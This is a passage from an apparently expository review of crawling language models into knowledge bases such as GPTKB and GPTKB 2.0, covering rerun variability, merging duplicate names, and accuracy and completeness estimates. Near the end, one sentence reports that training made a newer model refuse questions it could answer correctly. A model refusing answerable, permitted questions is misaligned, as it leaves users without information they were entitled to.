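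An open-ended crawl may never finish if the model keeps inventing names on even one topic. Giordano and Razniewski nevertheless use their results to justify stopping early. Since the crawls of Babylon ended within about 20 hops, they expect a crawl that stops at hop n to have completed every topic it entered by hop n − 20. GPTKB stopped at hop 10, so this rule doesn't guarantee that any of its topics is complete. Even if every topic took only eight hops, as the DAX 40 did, the rule would cover only the topics that GPTKB reached within two hops of Bush.

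### Running the same crawl again

Giordano and Razniewski repeated each of the three crawls ten times with the same seed and prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. Even so, the runs differed. They compared the entity names from each pair of runs, A and B, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names in both lists divided by the number in either:

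$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They also counted near matches, where the vectors representing the two names' meanings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

| Topic | Entities per run (± standard deviation) | Jaccard similarity | Names with an exact or near match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 ± 202 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 ± 29 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 ± 37 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

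The runs were similar in size but less so in content. For Babylon, about a third of the names in two runs combined appeared in both, so if the runs are the same size, about half of the names in each also appear in the other. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but "variably expressed". But wording seems to explain only part of the difference. In their figures, allowing near matches raises the overlap for Babylon from about half to 58.3%, so about four in ten names still have no counterpart in the other run.

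They also examined 20 entities that appeared in one run but not in a second. Five were in the second run under slightly different names, such as "God Marduk" and "Marduk". In two cases, the model treated the object as a plain value in the second run. Three were missing because the second run lacked the relation that led to them. The other ten, including Yahweh and the Valley of the Kings, were missing because it never reached the entities that had led to them. Missing an entity or relation early in a crawl can therefore exclude everything it would have led to.

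Well-known entities recurred more often across runs. For Babylon, the Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for the entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for those that Wikidata lacks. The number of triples about an entity also varied, from 14 to 40 for King Hammurabi. A figure called the Celestial Bull had seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight.

Asking the same question repeatedly separates this variation from the effects of missing links. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Most of the answers fell into two groups, 52 with about 21 triples each and 32 with about 38, while ten were not in a readable format. The 52 shorter answers contained 1,116 triples, of which 79 were distinct. On average, two of these answers shared about two-thirds of their triples, but each contained only about a quarter of the 79. Some of the 79 are rewordings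 of the same fact. Still, one question about an entity does not return everything the model would generate about it, and GPTKB was built by querying each entity only once.

One way to combine several runs is to keep only the triples that recur across them. The table shows how many distinct triples Giordano and Razniewski found in at least a given number of the ten runs.

| Minimum number of runs | Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
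|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
| 2 | 20,859 | 1,925 | 2,976 |
| 3 | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| 5 | 6,532 | 754 | 1,139 |
| 10 | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

About 61% of the triples about Babylon appeared in only one run, though this figure is too high because exact matching counts rewordings as different triples. For their published versions, Giordano and Razniewski required a triple to appear in three runs, which gave a knowledge base about as large as one from a single run. It is safer to keep every triple and record how many runs produced it, so that users can set their own threshold. A model can still repeat a mistake in every run, as it can across paraphrases.

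### Changing the seed, the language or the model

Identical reruns also provide a baseline for judging the effect of changing a setting. Giordano and Razniewski started crawls of Babylon from ten different seeds, including the minor goddess Tashmetum, and got an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33, the same as for identical reruns. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 gave 0.32. The seed result supports Hu and colleagues' view that the choice of seed hardly matters, at least within one well-connected topic.

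Language had a much larger effect. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian crawl had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. After machine translation into English, the average similarity between languages was only 0.06. Translation creates mismatches, but when the researchers instead compared the original names by meaning, still only 21.8% had a match. Among the models whose crawls ended, the average similarity was 0.27, not far below that of reruns of a single model.

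Open-ended crawls of different models overlap less. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) crawled GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, starting each time from Vannevar Bush. It asked for encyclopedia articles instead of triples and followed the links in the text. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. The crawls also reached the same subject by different routes. The GPT-5-mini crawl reached the Association for Computational Linguistics through the American Educational Research Association, and the Llama crawl reached it through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers.

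The low overlap does not show that each model lacks what the others wrote about, because none of the collections is complete. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles and the other two models about 120,000 each. Each collection includes pages whose links the program never followed because the run had ended, which Saeed and Razniewski label "terminal". DeepSeek's article on the Association for Computational Linguistics is terminal, so subjects it links to may be missing only because the crawl stopped there.

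### Epistemic twins and their dependence on the prompt

In *Epistemic Twins* (2026), Razniewski and colleagues argue that researchers should build large, readable approximations of all of a model's factual knowledge or beliefs. These "epistemic twins" would be written out before anyone has a particular question. In their view, benchmarks and research on a model's internals are both limited because a researcher has to know what to look for. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) adds that a crawl needs only the model's answers, unlike tests of how much text a model has memorised, which require access to the training data.

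GPTKB partly supports this. It contains 24,000 triples about people's hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, using relations that Hu and colleagues did not find in Wikidata.

But a crawl cannot copy a model's knowledge as closely as the word "twin" suggests, because the prompt influences what the model writes. GPTKB's prompt includes an instruction to return nothing for subjects that are not named entities, which excludes most general knowledge about things like photosynthesis or inflation. The numbers of facts suggested in the prompt also seem to have influenced the length of many answers. And because the model is always given the subject and has to supply the object, the crawl can miss facts that the model recalls only in the other direction. A crawl therefore only reduces availability bias, because the researcher still decides what kinds of fact count, even though they no longer choose the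 individual facts.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts may exist and call their result a lower bound, as Petroni and colleagues did with LAMA. Only the number of true triples in GPTKB can be a lower bound, because the total also includes false ones. Saeed and Razniewski used one prompt and one attempt per subject, and they also caution that their articles can omit facts that the model has.

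The effect of prompt wording is still unclear. Giordano and Razniewski varied the seed, temperature, language and model but left prompt wording for later work. Their method suits such a test because a small topic takes only a few hours to crawl. A researcher could crawl the same topic several times with each of two prompts, then compare the overlap between results from different prompts with the overlap between results from the same prompt. If the overlap between different prompts is clearly lower, the knowledge base depends on the wording.

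## Merging duplicate names and separating shared ones

A crawl stores things under whatever names the model uses, and this causes two kinds of error. In GPTKB, the knowledge base that Hu and colleagues crawled from GPT-4o-mini, one river has five entries: "Elbe", "River Elbe", "river Elbe", "Elbe River" and "The Elbe River". A user who looks up "Elbe" gets only part of what the model produced about the river. The opposite error occurs with "Munich", which refers to the city in (Europe, has major city, Munich) and to Steven Spielberg's 2005 film in (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). A program that identifies things by name merges the two, so its graph lists a city among an actor's works.

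Consolidation means merging different names for one thing and separating different things that share a name. For GPTKB, Hu and colleagues merged names after the crawl had finished. For its successor, GPTKB 2.0, they consolidated names during the crawl, because a program that has only the finished list of names cannot separate different things listed under the same name.

### Clustering relations and classes after the crawl

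Relations and classes also have duplicate names. GPT-4o-mini produced 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA", and 103,000 class names. Hu and colleagues merged them with a clustering program that represents each name as a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. The program works down the list of relations from the most frequent to the least. It compares each relation r with all the more frequent ones and picks the most similar. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, r joins that relation's cluster. Otherwise r starts a new one. With f(r) as the number of times r occurs and f_max as the frequency of the most common relation, the threshold is

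$$\theta(r) = \min\left\{0.95,\ \max\left\{0.75,\ 1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}\right\}\right\}$$

In the finished GPTKB, the most common relation is "instance of", with 3.1 million triples. If we use that count as f_max, a relation that occurs 5,000 times gets a threshold of 1.4 × 8.52 / 14.95, or about 0.80. For a relation that occurs 30,000 times, the formula gives 0.97, which the upper limit reduces to 0.95. Every relation with fewer than about 3,000 occurrences gets the minimum, 0.75. Rare names therefore merge easily, while a common name merges only if it is almost identical to a more common one.

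Hu and colleagues later used the same method on their crawl of GPT-4.1, as Hu and colleagues describe in their account of GPTKB v1.5.

| Crawled model | Relations before | Relations after | Classes before | Classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 788,000 | 567,000 | 103,000 | 4,715 |
| GPT-4.1 | 936,000 | 381,000 | 220,000 | 32,000 |

The large drop in the number of classes is partly deliberate, since many of the names were very specific classes rather than duplicates. Merging these into broader classes loses detail that a hierarchy could preserve, so after the clustering Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini draft general categories and place each remaining class under the narrowest one that fitted. Llama 3.1 70B judged 64% of the resulting subclass links to be correct.

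The clustering program compares only the names of relations, so it can merge relations that run in opposite directions. For example, (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) and (Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple) both mean that Jobs founded Apple. If the program merges "founder of" into "founder", the second triple becomes (Steve Jobs, founder, Apple), which means that Apple founded Steve Jobs. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* found this error in the GPT-4.1 version, where "founder" and "author" wrongly appear to hold in both directions. The audit's researchers also collected 50 triples that they could not verify as correct, and nine of these had odd relations, probably because of clustering. One gives the television series *Connections* the "method" tt0078588, which is its identifier in the film database IMDb.

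Clusters can also grow by chains, because a relation needs to resemble only one member to join. The first and last members of a long chain may therefore have little in common. A second check on each cluster could catch some of these errors. *AutoOntic* (2026), a method for building knowledge graphs from text, has a language model read the relation names in each cluster and approve the cluster or split it into smaller groups.

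### Finding duplicate entities

Entities are harder to merge because there are so many of them. Comparing every pair of GPTKB's 2.9 million entities would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons, so Hu and colleagues looked for duplicates only among people with the same recorded birth date. Two entries counted as duplicates if their name similarity was above 0.85 and 30% of their triples were identical. This rule is meant to merge pairs such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy".

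The program will miss many other duplicates. If the model gives someone different birth dates under two names, the program never compares the entries. Requiring identical triples is also strict, because a model often words the same fact differently. For example, one entry for the Elbe lists "various fish species" as its wildlife and another lists "fish species". The river's five entries would have stayed separate anyway because it is not a person.

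These leftover duplicates are useful for studying how consistent the model is, because each entry records a separate answer to nearly the same question. For example, three of the Elbe entries give the river's length as 1,094 km and two give 1,091 km. A perfectly merged crawl would have asked about the river once and recorded only one length.

The GPT-4.1 version still has duplicates too. The audit found 112,000 subjects linked to 124,000 other entities by relations such as "also known as", so at least 2% of its entities are extra names for something already counted. The true share is probably higher, since this check finds a duplicate only if the model listed the other name.

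### Why clustering cannot separate a shared name

A clustering program assigns each distinct name on a list to one cluster. "Munich" is on the list once, however many things it refers to, so it goes into only one cluster. A stricter threshold would leave more names unmerged but would never produce two entries called "Munich". A check like the one in *AutoOntic* has the same limit, because it can split a group of names but not a single name.

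The missing facts also cannot be recovered at the end of a crawl. The program queries the model about "Munich" only once, and if the output is about the city, the director and cast of the film *Munich* never enter the knowledge base. The crawl of GPT-4.1 contains many such cases. For example, it reached Eliza Hamilton as the wife of a character in the play *Hamilton*, but the query for her name returned facts about the historical person. The audit counted more than 4,000 family triples that link fictional characters to real people.

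The usual way to avoid such confusion is to link every name to an identifier in Wikidata. This works only for things that Wikidata contains, and a crawl is supposed to find others as well. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) instead describes a program that creates its own identifiers as it crawls.

### How GPTKB 2.0 decides what a name refers to

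GPTKB 2.0, described in August 2026, gives each entity an identifier, a main name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. Two entities can share a name if their descriptions differ.

| Name | Other names | Description in brief | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | München | Bavaria's capital city | E21335 |
| Munich | – | Historical thriller film from 2005 | E854833 |
| Île-de-France region | Île-de-France | France's most populous region | E6961 |

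GPT-5.1 supplies the facts and writes the descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini determines whether names refer to the same thing. In a test on 100 cases, both models were right 99% of the time, compared with 86% for the still cheaper GPT-5-nano. If the knowledge base already contains the city of Munich when the crawl produces (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the program takes five steps.

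1. **Decide whether the object is an entity.** GPT-5-mini sees the whole triple, because the name alone may not be enough. "01099" is a postcode in (Neustadt Dresden, postal code, 01099) but a band in (Frisch, part of band, 01099).
2. **Match by source triple.** The program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads their descriptions and the triple, then chooses one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". An actor's notable work is unlikely to be a city, so here it should choose "none of the above". When it does find a match, the new name joins that entity's list of other names. "The Big Apple" became another name for New York City in this way.
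3. **Write a description.** If nothing matched, GPT-5.1 describes the new entity in one sentence, again with the triple as context.
4. **Match by description.** The program looks for existing entities with exactly the same name and retrieves the five whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. GPT-5-mini decides whether any of them is the same thing. If none is, the new entity gets its own identifier.
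5. **Ask for facts.** When the new entity's turn comes, the prompt includes its description, so that GPT-5.1 returns facts about the film.

The second match is for names that many entities share. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", each at a different university. All of them match the name perfectly, so the five candidates in the first match may not include the right one.

Hu and colleagues tested this second match by building a smaller knowledge base without it. They sampled 100 merges and found that in 22 of them the entity already had another duplicate elsewhere. In the full version, they found duplicates for only five of 100 entities. The comparison is biased towards the full version, however, because those 100 were sampled at random from all entities, more than half of which occur only once in the knowledge base. An entity that has already been merged has had more chances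 to acquire a duplicate.

In the smaller version, the program also wrongly merged five of 100 new entities into existing ones. Hu and colleagues write that the second match could have prevented this, but it is hard to see how, since that match examines only names that the first one left unmatched.

The procedure depends on the generated descriptions. If GPT-5.1 describes an entity wrongly, it may also return facts about the wrong thing, and later names may match the wrong entry.

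### Processing many names at once

Matching names one at a time would be far too slow for a crawl of this size, but matching them all at once creates duplicates. Suppose the program handles (BMW, founding location, "Munich, Germany") and (Europe, has major city, "Munich") at the same moment, before the city has an entry. Neither name is among the other's candidates, so the program creates two entries for the city.

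GPTKB 2.0 avoids this by delaying some matches. The program groups similar names that are awaiting a match and takes the earliest name in each group. If it has already matched that name more than 50 times, the entity almost certainly has an entry, so the program processes all the triples containing the name together. Otherwise it processes only the first of them and holds the rest of the group for a later batch. By then, it has either matched the first triple to an existing entity or created a new one. In a check of 100 pairs with the same name processed in one batch, the right candidate was available every time.

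The program also skips the matching step once a combination of relation and object, such as "country" and "France", has occurred more than 50 times and always led to the same entity. It then reuses that result. Hu and colleagues checked 100 of the reused results, and all were correct.

### How accurate the merges and splits are

The crawl again started from Vannevar Bush. It produced 2,316,275 different names, which the program reduced to 1,592,185 entities. Of these, 131,990 share their name with at least one other entity. A crawl that went by names alone would have merged those with the same name. It would also list 365 members of the eurozone, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0 and 21 in reality. GPTKB 2.0 still lists too many partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities.

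Hu and colleagues checked four samples of 100 decisions by hand.

| Decision | Correct | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merged an object with an entity of the same name | 98 | Two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived a century apart |
| Merged an object with an entity of a different name | 91 | GSettings and dconf, two related pieces of Linux software |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100 | None found |
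| Kept entities with different names apart | 95 | "Plaza Etiopía" and "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia", one square in Mexico City |

Samples of 100 leave considerable uncertainty about the error rate. Nine errors are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, and zero errors with a rate of up to about 3%.

The check on entities with different names is the weakest of the four. Nobody can search 1.6 million entities by hand for duplicates, so the researchers looked only at the 20 entities whose names were most similar to each sampled entity's name. This would catch "River Elbe" but probably not "The Big Apple", which doesn't resemble "New York City". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the true accuracy may be lower than 95%. Even at 95%, about 80,000 entities would have a duplicate.

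Popular entities may also accumulate wrongly merged names. According to *GPTKB 2.0*, which describes the project's website, the United States has 128 names in the knowledge base and the Academy Award for Best Cinematography has 109. An award is unlikely to have that many true synonyms, so some of these names may refer to other things. Readers can check this on the website, which shows the triple and the candidates GPT-5-mini was given when it made each merge.

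Relations and classes go through a simpler version of the procedure, with one match and no "unsure" option. Hu and colleagues found 89% of merges and 91% of splits correct for relations, and 87% and 94% for classes. Once a relation has an entry, the program links every later use of the same name to it without checking, so if the model uses "position" both for a footballer's role on the pitch and for a politician's office, both meanings share one entry. Many of the 207,633 remaining relations are also less useful than they could be because their names contain part of the fact. For example, the relation in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75 km) works only for distances to Dresden.

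### The cost in money and time

GPTKB 2.0 took 70 days to build and cost $6,992 for 47.7 million requests to OpenAI's models. Questions about entities made up 59.5% of the cost, and deciding which objects were entities made up 22.6%. The two matching steps made up only 8.7%, or about $600, and entity descriptions made up 7.5%.

The larger drawback was the time the crawl took. The GPT-4.1 crawl, which merged names only afterwards, took just 18 days and produced nearly four times as many entities, though it cost about twice as much and many of the entities are duplicates. The comparison is rough because the two crawls used different models, but having to process some names in order probably explains part of the delay.

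Merging during the crawl also saves some work, because the program doesn't query the model about the same thing again under another name. Hu and colleagues tested this by crawling ancient Babylon twice, once with merging and once by name alone, and stopping each crawl at 2,700 entities. In the crawl with merging, 883 of the entities had 4,670 names between them. Only 447 of those 883 appeared in the crawl without merging, which they attribute to that crawl's inefficiency. Merging might also help a crawl finish, since duplicate names were the main reason Giordano and Razniewski's Italian crawl kept going.

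## Judging accuracy and completeness

A knowledge base can identify an entity correctly and still contain false facts about it. In GPTKB, most of the triples about the cartoonist Jorge Cham are correct, but GPT-4o-mini invented his wife, "Tanya K. K. Cham". Nobody can check all 101 million of GPTKB's triples, so researchers estimate its accuracy by checking a random sample.

### Checking one triple

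Hu and colleagues checked GPTKB in four steps:

1. Draw a triple at random.
2. Search the web for its subject and object together.
3. Collect snippets, which are short extracts, from the top five pages.
4. Give the triple and the snippets to a judge, who chooses a label.

They asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to decide whether the snippets supported the triple, without drawing on its own knowledge.

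In the version of the labels used for GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues call a triple true if web sources directly support it, plausible if the sources fit it but do not state it, implausible if it fits the sources poorly, and false if they contradict it. Their human judge labelled (Calusa Beach, located in, Monroe County, Florida) true. The judge labelled (*The Theory of Wages*, main subject, unemployment) false, since the book is about how labour markets determine wages. (Victoria Street railway station, distance from, Maitland railway station) was labelled implausible, as it names a second station where there should be a distance.

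"Plausible" is the hardest label to interpret, because it can cover both obscure facts and convincing errors. If five search snippets do not mention someone's birthplace, the judge cannot tell whether the claimed birthplace is correct. Accuracy in these tests therefore means agreement with what a web search finds.

### How much a sample can show

If a judge labels n randomly chosen triples, the estimated accuracy is the share labelled true:

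$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t \in \text{sample}} \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is true}]$$

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies this method to links between names and concepts. It stresses that the estimate must be unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true accuracy. Simple random sampling gives an unbiased estimate. A researcher who instead draws the same number of triples from each hop of a crawl has to weight each hop by its size, or the small early hops will count too much.

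For GPTKB 2.0, the human judge labelled 189 of 200 triples true, or 94.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.945 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.945 \times 0.055}{200}} = 0.945 \pm 0.032$$

so the true figure probably lies between about 91% and 98%. However, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) strongly discourages this formula for shares near 0 or 1, where the interval misses the true value too often. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 90.4% to 96.9%.

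The choice of formula matters more for rare outcomes. The judge labelled four of the 200 triples false. The usual formula gives a range of 0.1% to 3.9% for the share of false triples, and Wilson's gives 0.8% to 5.0%. In a knowledge base of 38.4 million triples, Wilson's range amounts to between 300,000 and 1.9 million false triples.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the judge, who was one of the researchers who built GPTKB 2.0. A second member of the team labelled 100 of the same triples and found 90% true. The two agreed on 90 of the 100, only slightly more than the about 85 expected by chance if two people independently label 94.5% and 90% of triples true.

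### Three results that do not form a trend

The table shows the main accuracy figures for the three versions of GPTKB.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| True | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | (label not used) | 1.0% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | A researcher |
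| Judge saw a description of the subject | No | No | Yes |

The share of true triples tripled across the three tests, but this does not measure how much the models improved, because the set of labels, the judge, the evidence and the information about the subject changed along with the crawled model. GPT-4.1 looks worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by share of false triples.

Accuracy varied by model when Hu and colleagues applied one method to about 20,000 entities from each of three models. The judge rated 38% of triples true for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 78% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-4.1 did in a separate test, perhaps because GPT-4o's smaller crawl stayed closer to well-known entities.

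Accuracy estimates also depend on whether the judge can read a description of the subject. *GPTKB 2.0* reports that an automatic judge, running its own web searches, labelled 92.8% of 1,000 triples from the knowledge base true when it had a one-sentence description of the subject, and 80.0% when it did not. Without descriptions, the share labelled false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. A description identifies which of many people called John Martin a triple is about, so without one the judge probably labelled some true triples unsupported. But GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, and if it invented both, the description can make the triple look better supported than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

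The 80.0% also appears to be an average over three judges. Hu and colleagues list their separate results, in percent:

| Judge, without descriptions | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed search terms | 79.9 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own searches | 76.2 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own searches | 83.9 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

These columns average 80.0, 10.3 and 7.7, matching the figures in *GPTKB 2.0*. All three judges found a smaller share of true triples than the 92.8%, so the drop does not depend on any one judge. But the rise in false triples comes almost entirely from Llama 4 Scout, which could not adapt its searches and never chose "plausible".

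Llama 4 Scout's results also resemble those for GPTKB v1.5, where another Llama model judged triples using fixed search terms and no descriptions. Under these similar conditions, GPT-5.1 leads GPT-4.1 by about five points instead of nearly 20. This comparison is still rough because the judges are different Llama models and the GPT-4.1 crawl covered almost four times as many entities.

A model can also improve its accuracy by producing fewer triples. When Hu and colleagues were choosing a model for GPTKB 2.0, they checked 200 triples by hand, again without descriptions. They found that 86.5% of GPT-5-nano's triples were true, compared with 83.5% of GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5-nano produced a median of eight triples per entity and GPT-5.1 produced 47. They chose GPT-5.1, accepting slightly lower accuracy for far more facts.

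### What the GPT-4.1 version contains

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* examined GPTKB v1.5 in more detail than anyone has examined the other two versions. The contents of GPTKB v1.5 differ greatly from Wikidata's. People make up 19% of its entities, and films and companies about 2% each. In Wikidata, 38% of entries are scholarly articles, 10% are people and 7% are astronomical objects. GPTKB v1.5 also has many relations that involve a judgement of importance, such as "notable work", which appears in 1.5 million triples.

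In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts, 0.2% to science, and none to mathematics. The audit presents this as evidence of a gap in GPT-4.1's knowledge. But the prompts were restricted to named entities, which excludes most general scientific knowledge and probably explains part of the imbalance.

The nationalities it records lean heavily towards English-speaking countries.

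| Nationality | Share in GPTKB v1.5 (%) | Share of world population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5 | 4.3 |
| British | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| Indian | 3.6 | 18.2 |
| Chinese | 1 | 17.6 |

The comparison is loose because the knowledge base includes people who died long ago, but it reveals an imbalance that a direct question did not. When asked, ChatGPT answered that it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, whereas GPTKB v1.5 has 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one.

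The gender figures are harder to interpret. GPTKB v1.5 describes 196,000 entities as female and 168,000 as male, a ratio of 1.16, while Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. The audit attributes this to deliberate efforts to reduce gender bias in GPT-4.1. But the knowledge base gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so the ratio may depend on when GPT-4.1 mentions gender. Among politicians whose gender is given, there are 3.12 women for every man, which would make sense if it mentions gender mainly when a politician is a woman.

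The original GPTKB supports this reading. It has 15,000 female and 8,000 male gender values, yet Hu and colleagues found more people with male first names (47%) than female ones (37%). GPTKB 2.0 reverses the balance, with 70,000 male and 34,000 female gender values.

### Where the GPT-4.1 version goes wrong

Accuracy varied only moderately by subject. The table gives the judge's labels from the audit, in percent.

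| Subject area | False | Plausible | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 17.5 | 6.8 | 75.7 |
| People | 19.3 | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Politics | 27.3 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| Organisations | 20.0 | 7.8 | 72.2 |
| Science | 23.8 | 5.6 | 70.6 |
| Business | 23.0 | 8.1 | 68.9 |
| Sports | 24.1 | 8.4 | 67.5 |

The audit suggests that business and sports do worst because their facts are more often numerical and change faster. It also suggests that politics has no "plausible" triples because the model reflects polarised political debate. A simpler explanation for the politics result is that the sample was small. The figures are exactly what eight true and three false triples would give, though a larger sample with the same ratio would also fit.

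To see what kinds of mistakes GPT-4.1 makes, the auditors sampled triples until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct.

| Problem | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 32 | William McKinley as current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district |
| Subject that is obscure, ambiguous or non-existent | 9 | John Stewart, a British Army officer who died in 1811 |
| Odd relation, probably from clustering | 9 | The IMDb identifier listed as the "method" of *Connections* |

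Most wrong objects are closely related to the right answer. For example, McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district, and he died in 1901. Such mistakes are hard to spot without looking up the facts. The nine triples with doubtful subjects are not necessarily false, since the researchers may have found too little about a real person. The nine with odd relations probably result more from the clustering than from GPT-4.1.

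The audit contrasts the overall 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and concludes that the model is less accurate than benchmarks suggest. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can pick the right answer without being able to produce it. GPT-4.1 also answered only 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' tests. People chose those questions partly for their difficulty, whereas in a crawl the model can output whatever it recalls most easily.

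### Facts that should come in pairs

Some errors and gaps are visible without a web search. If (A, spouse, B) is true, then so is (B, spouse, A), and a complete knowledge base would contain both. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse triples have their reverse. The figure for sibling triples is 23%, the highest among the common symmetric relations. The share for spouses was even lower in the original GPTKB, where only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples were symmetric. Of its 61,000 "parent company" triples, only 6,000 had a matching "subsidiary" triple.

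A crawl could miss the inverse of a triple because the model left it out of a long answer. In the audit, researchers tested this by asking GPT-4.1 directly for the missing inverses of 100 spouse triples. The model returned the expected person in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13%, and hallucinated in the rest. Incomplete answers during the crawl therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

The audit concludes that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test required it to recall a name, which is a different task. The result is closer to the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but fails to recall it in the other. Some of the original triples must also have been false. If a model invents a wife for someone, as GPT-4o-mini did for Jorge Cham, it has no real marriage to recall when asked who her husband is.

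A program could fill in missing spouse triples by adding the reverse of each existing one, but this would also duplicate every invented marriage. It is more useful to query the model about each spouse separately and compare the answers. If the model names B as A's spouse and A as B's, the two answers support each other. If the answers conflict, at least one may be wrong, although both can be correct if someone has remarried.

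### Rare entities

The first two versions of GPTKB give conflicting evidence on whether accuracy falls as a crawl moves away from its seed. In the original, Hu and colleagues could confirm that 80% of entities in the first five hops existed, but only about 70% at hop ten. The share of true triples was 38% in the first five hops and 31% overall. GPT-4o-mini had begun to generate series of made-up entities, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". In GPTKB v1.5, the share of entities found in Wikidata also fell with distance, but the share of true triples stayed about the same.

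The difference between the models may explain this. Hu and colleagues expected the unreliable region to start further out in larger models but not to disappear, and GPT-4.1's ten hops may not have reached it. The sample may also have been too small to show a modest decline. The audit checked 100 triples per hop, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 8.5 points at 75%.

Distance from the seed is also a poor measure of rarity, since the Boston Tea Party is three hops from the seed, Vannevar Bush. The prompt instructed the model to return an empty list for subjects it did not know, which should remove many of the hardest cases. The stable accuracy in GPTKB v1.5 therefore shows that what GPT-4.1 wrote about distant entities was about as reliable as what it wrote about closer ones, but it does not show that the model knew as much about them.

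When researchers rather than the models choose the facts, models do much worse on rare ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% correctly in the sixth tier, and the best models answered about 22% to 28% correctly in the seventh. The seventh tier includes questions about computer scientists with as few as 10 citations. Li used models' answers to help sort the questions into tiers, so some of the decline comes from the test's design.

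For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues separately examined the entities missing from Wikidata, which made up 36.8% of a sample of 1,000. They could verify 90.5% of these, compared with 96.0% of entities in general. The real difference in accuracy may be smaller, because the web has less evidence about obscure entities. Li drew candidate questions about obscure entities from Wikidata, which people edit, and between 33% and 46% still failed an independent web check.

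### Why completeness has no direct measure

The completeness of an extracted knowledge base is the share of the model's facts that it contains. If K is the set of true facts the model holds and B the set of triples in the knowledge base, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B \cap K|}{|K|}$$

Researchers can estimate the numerator from a sample, but K is unknown, and finding it was the purpose of the crawl. They could replace K with a list of Wikidata facts that the model gets right, but this would bring back availability bias.

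Comparing repeated crawls gives a partial estimate of completeness, by a method ecologists use to count fish. If two independent catches of n₁ and n₂ fish have m in common, the lake holds roughly n₁n₂/m fish. Giordano and Razniewski's crawls on the topic of ancient Babylon each found about 1,670 entities, and their similarity score implies that two runs shared about 830. The formula then gives a total of roughly 3,400 entities, so each run found about half.

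This estimate assumes that every entity is equally easy to find. Famous entities turn up in most runs, which makes the total too low, while alternative names for the same thing make it too high. The estimate also omits anything the prompt never elicits, including facts that researchers can read from a model's hidden states but that never appear in its answers.

Training can also make a model refuse questions it could answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's questions and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, which count as wrong answers.

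### What capacity estimates add

Another approach is to ask how many facts a model of a given size could store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information each one contained. A birth city chosen from 200 equally likely cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits. The city where someone works adds no information because the employer determines it.

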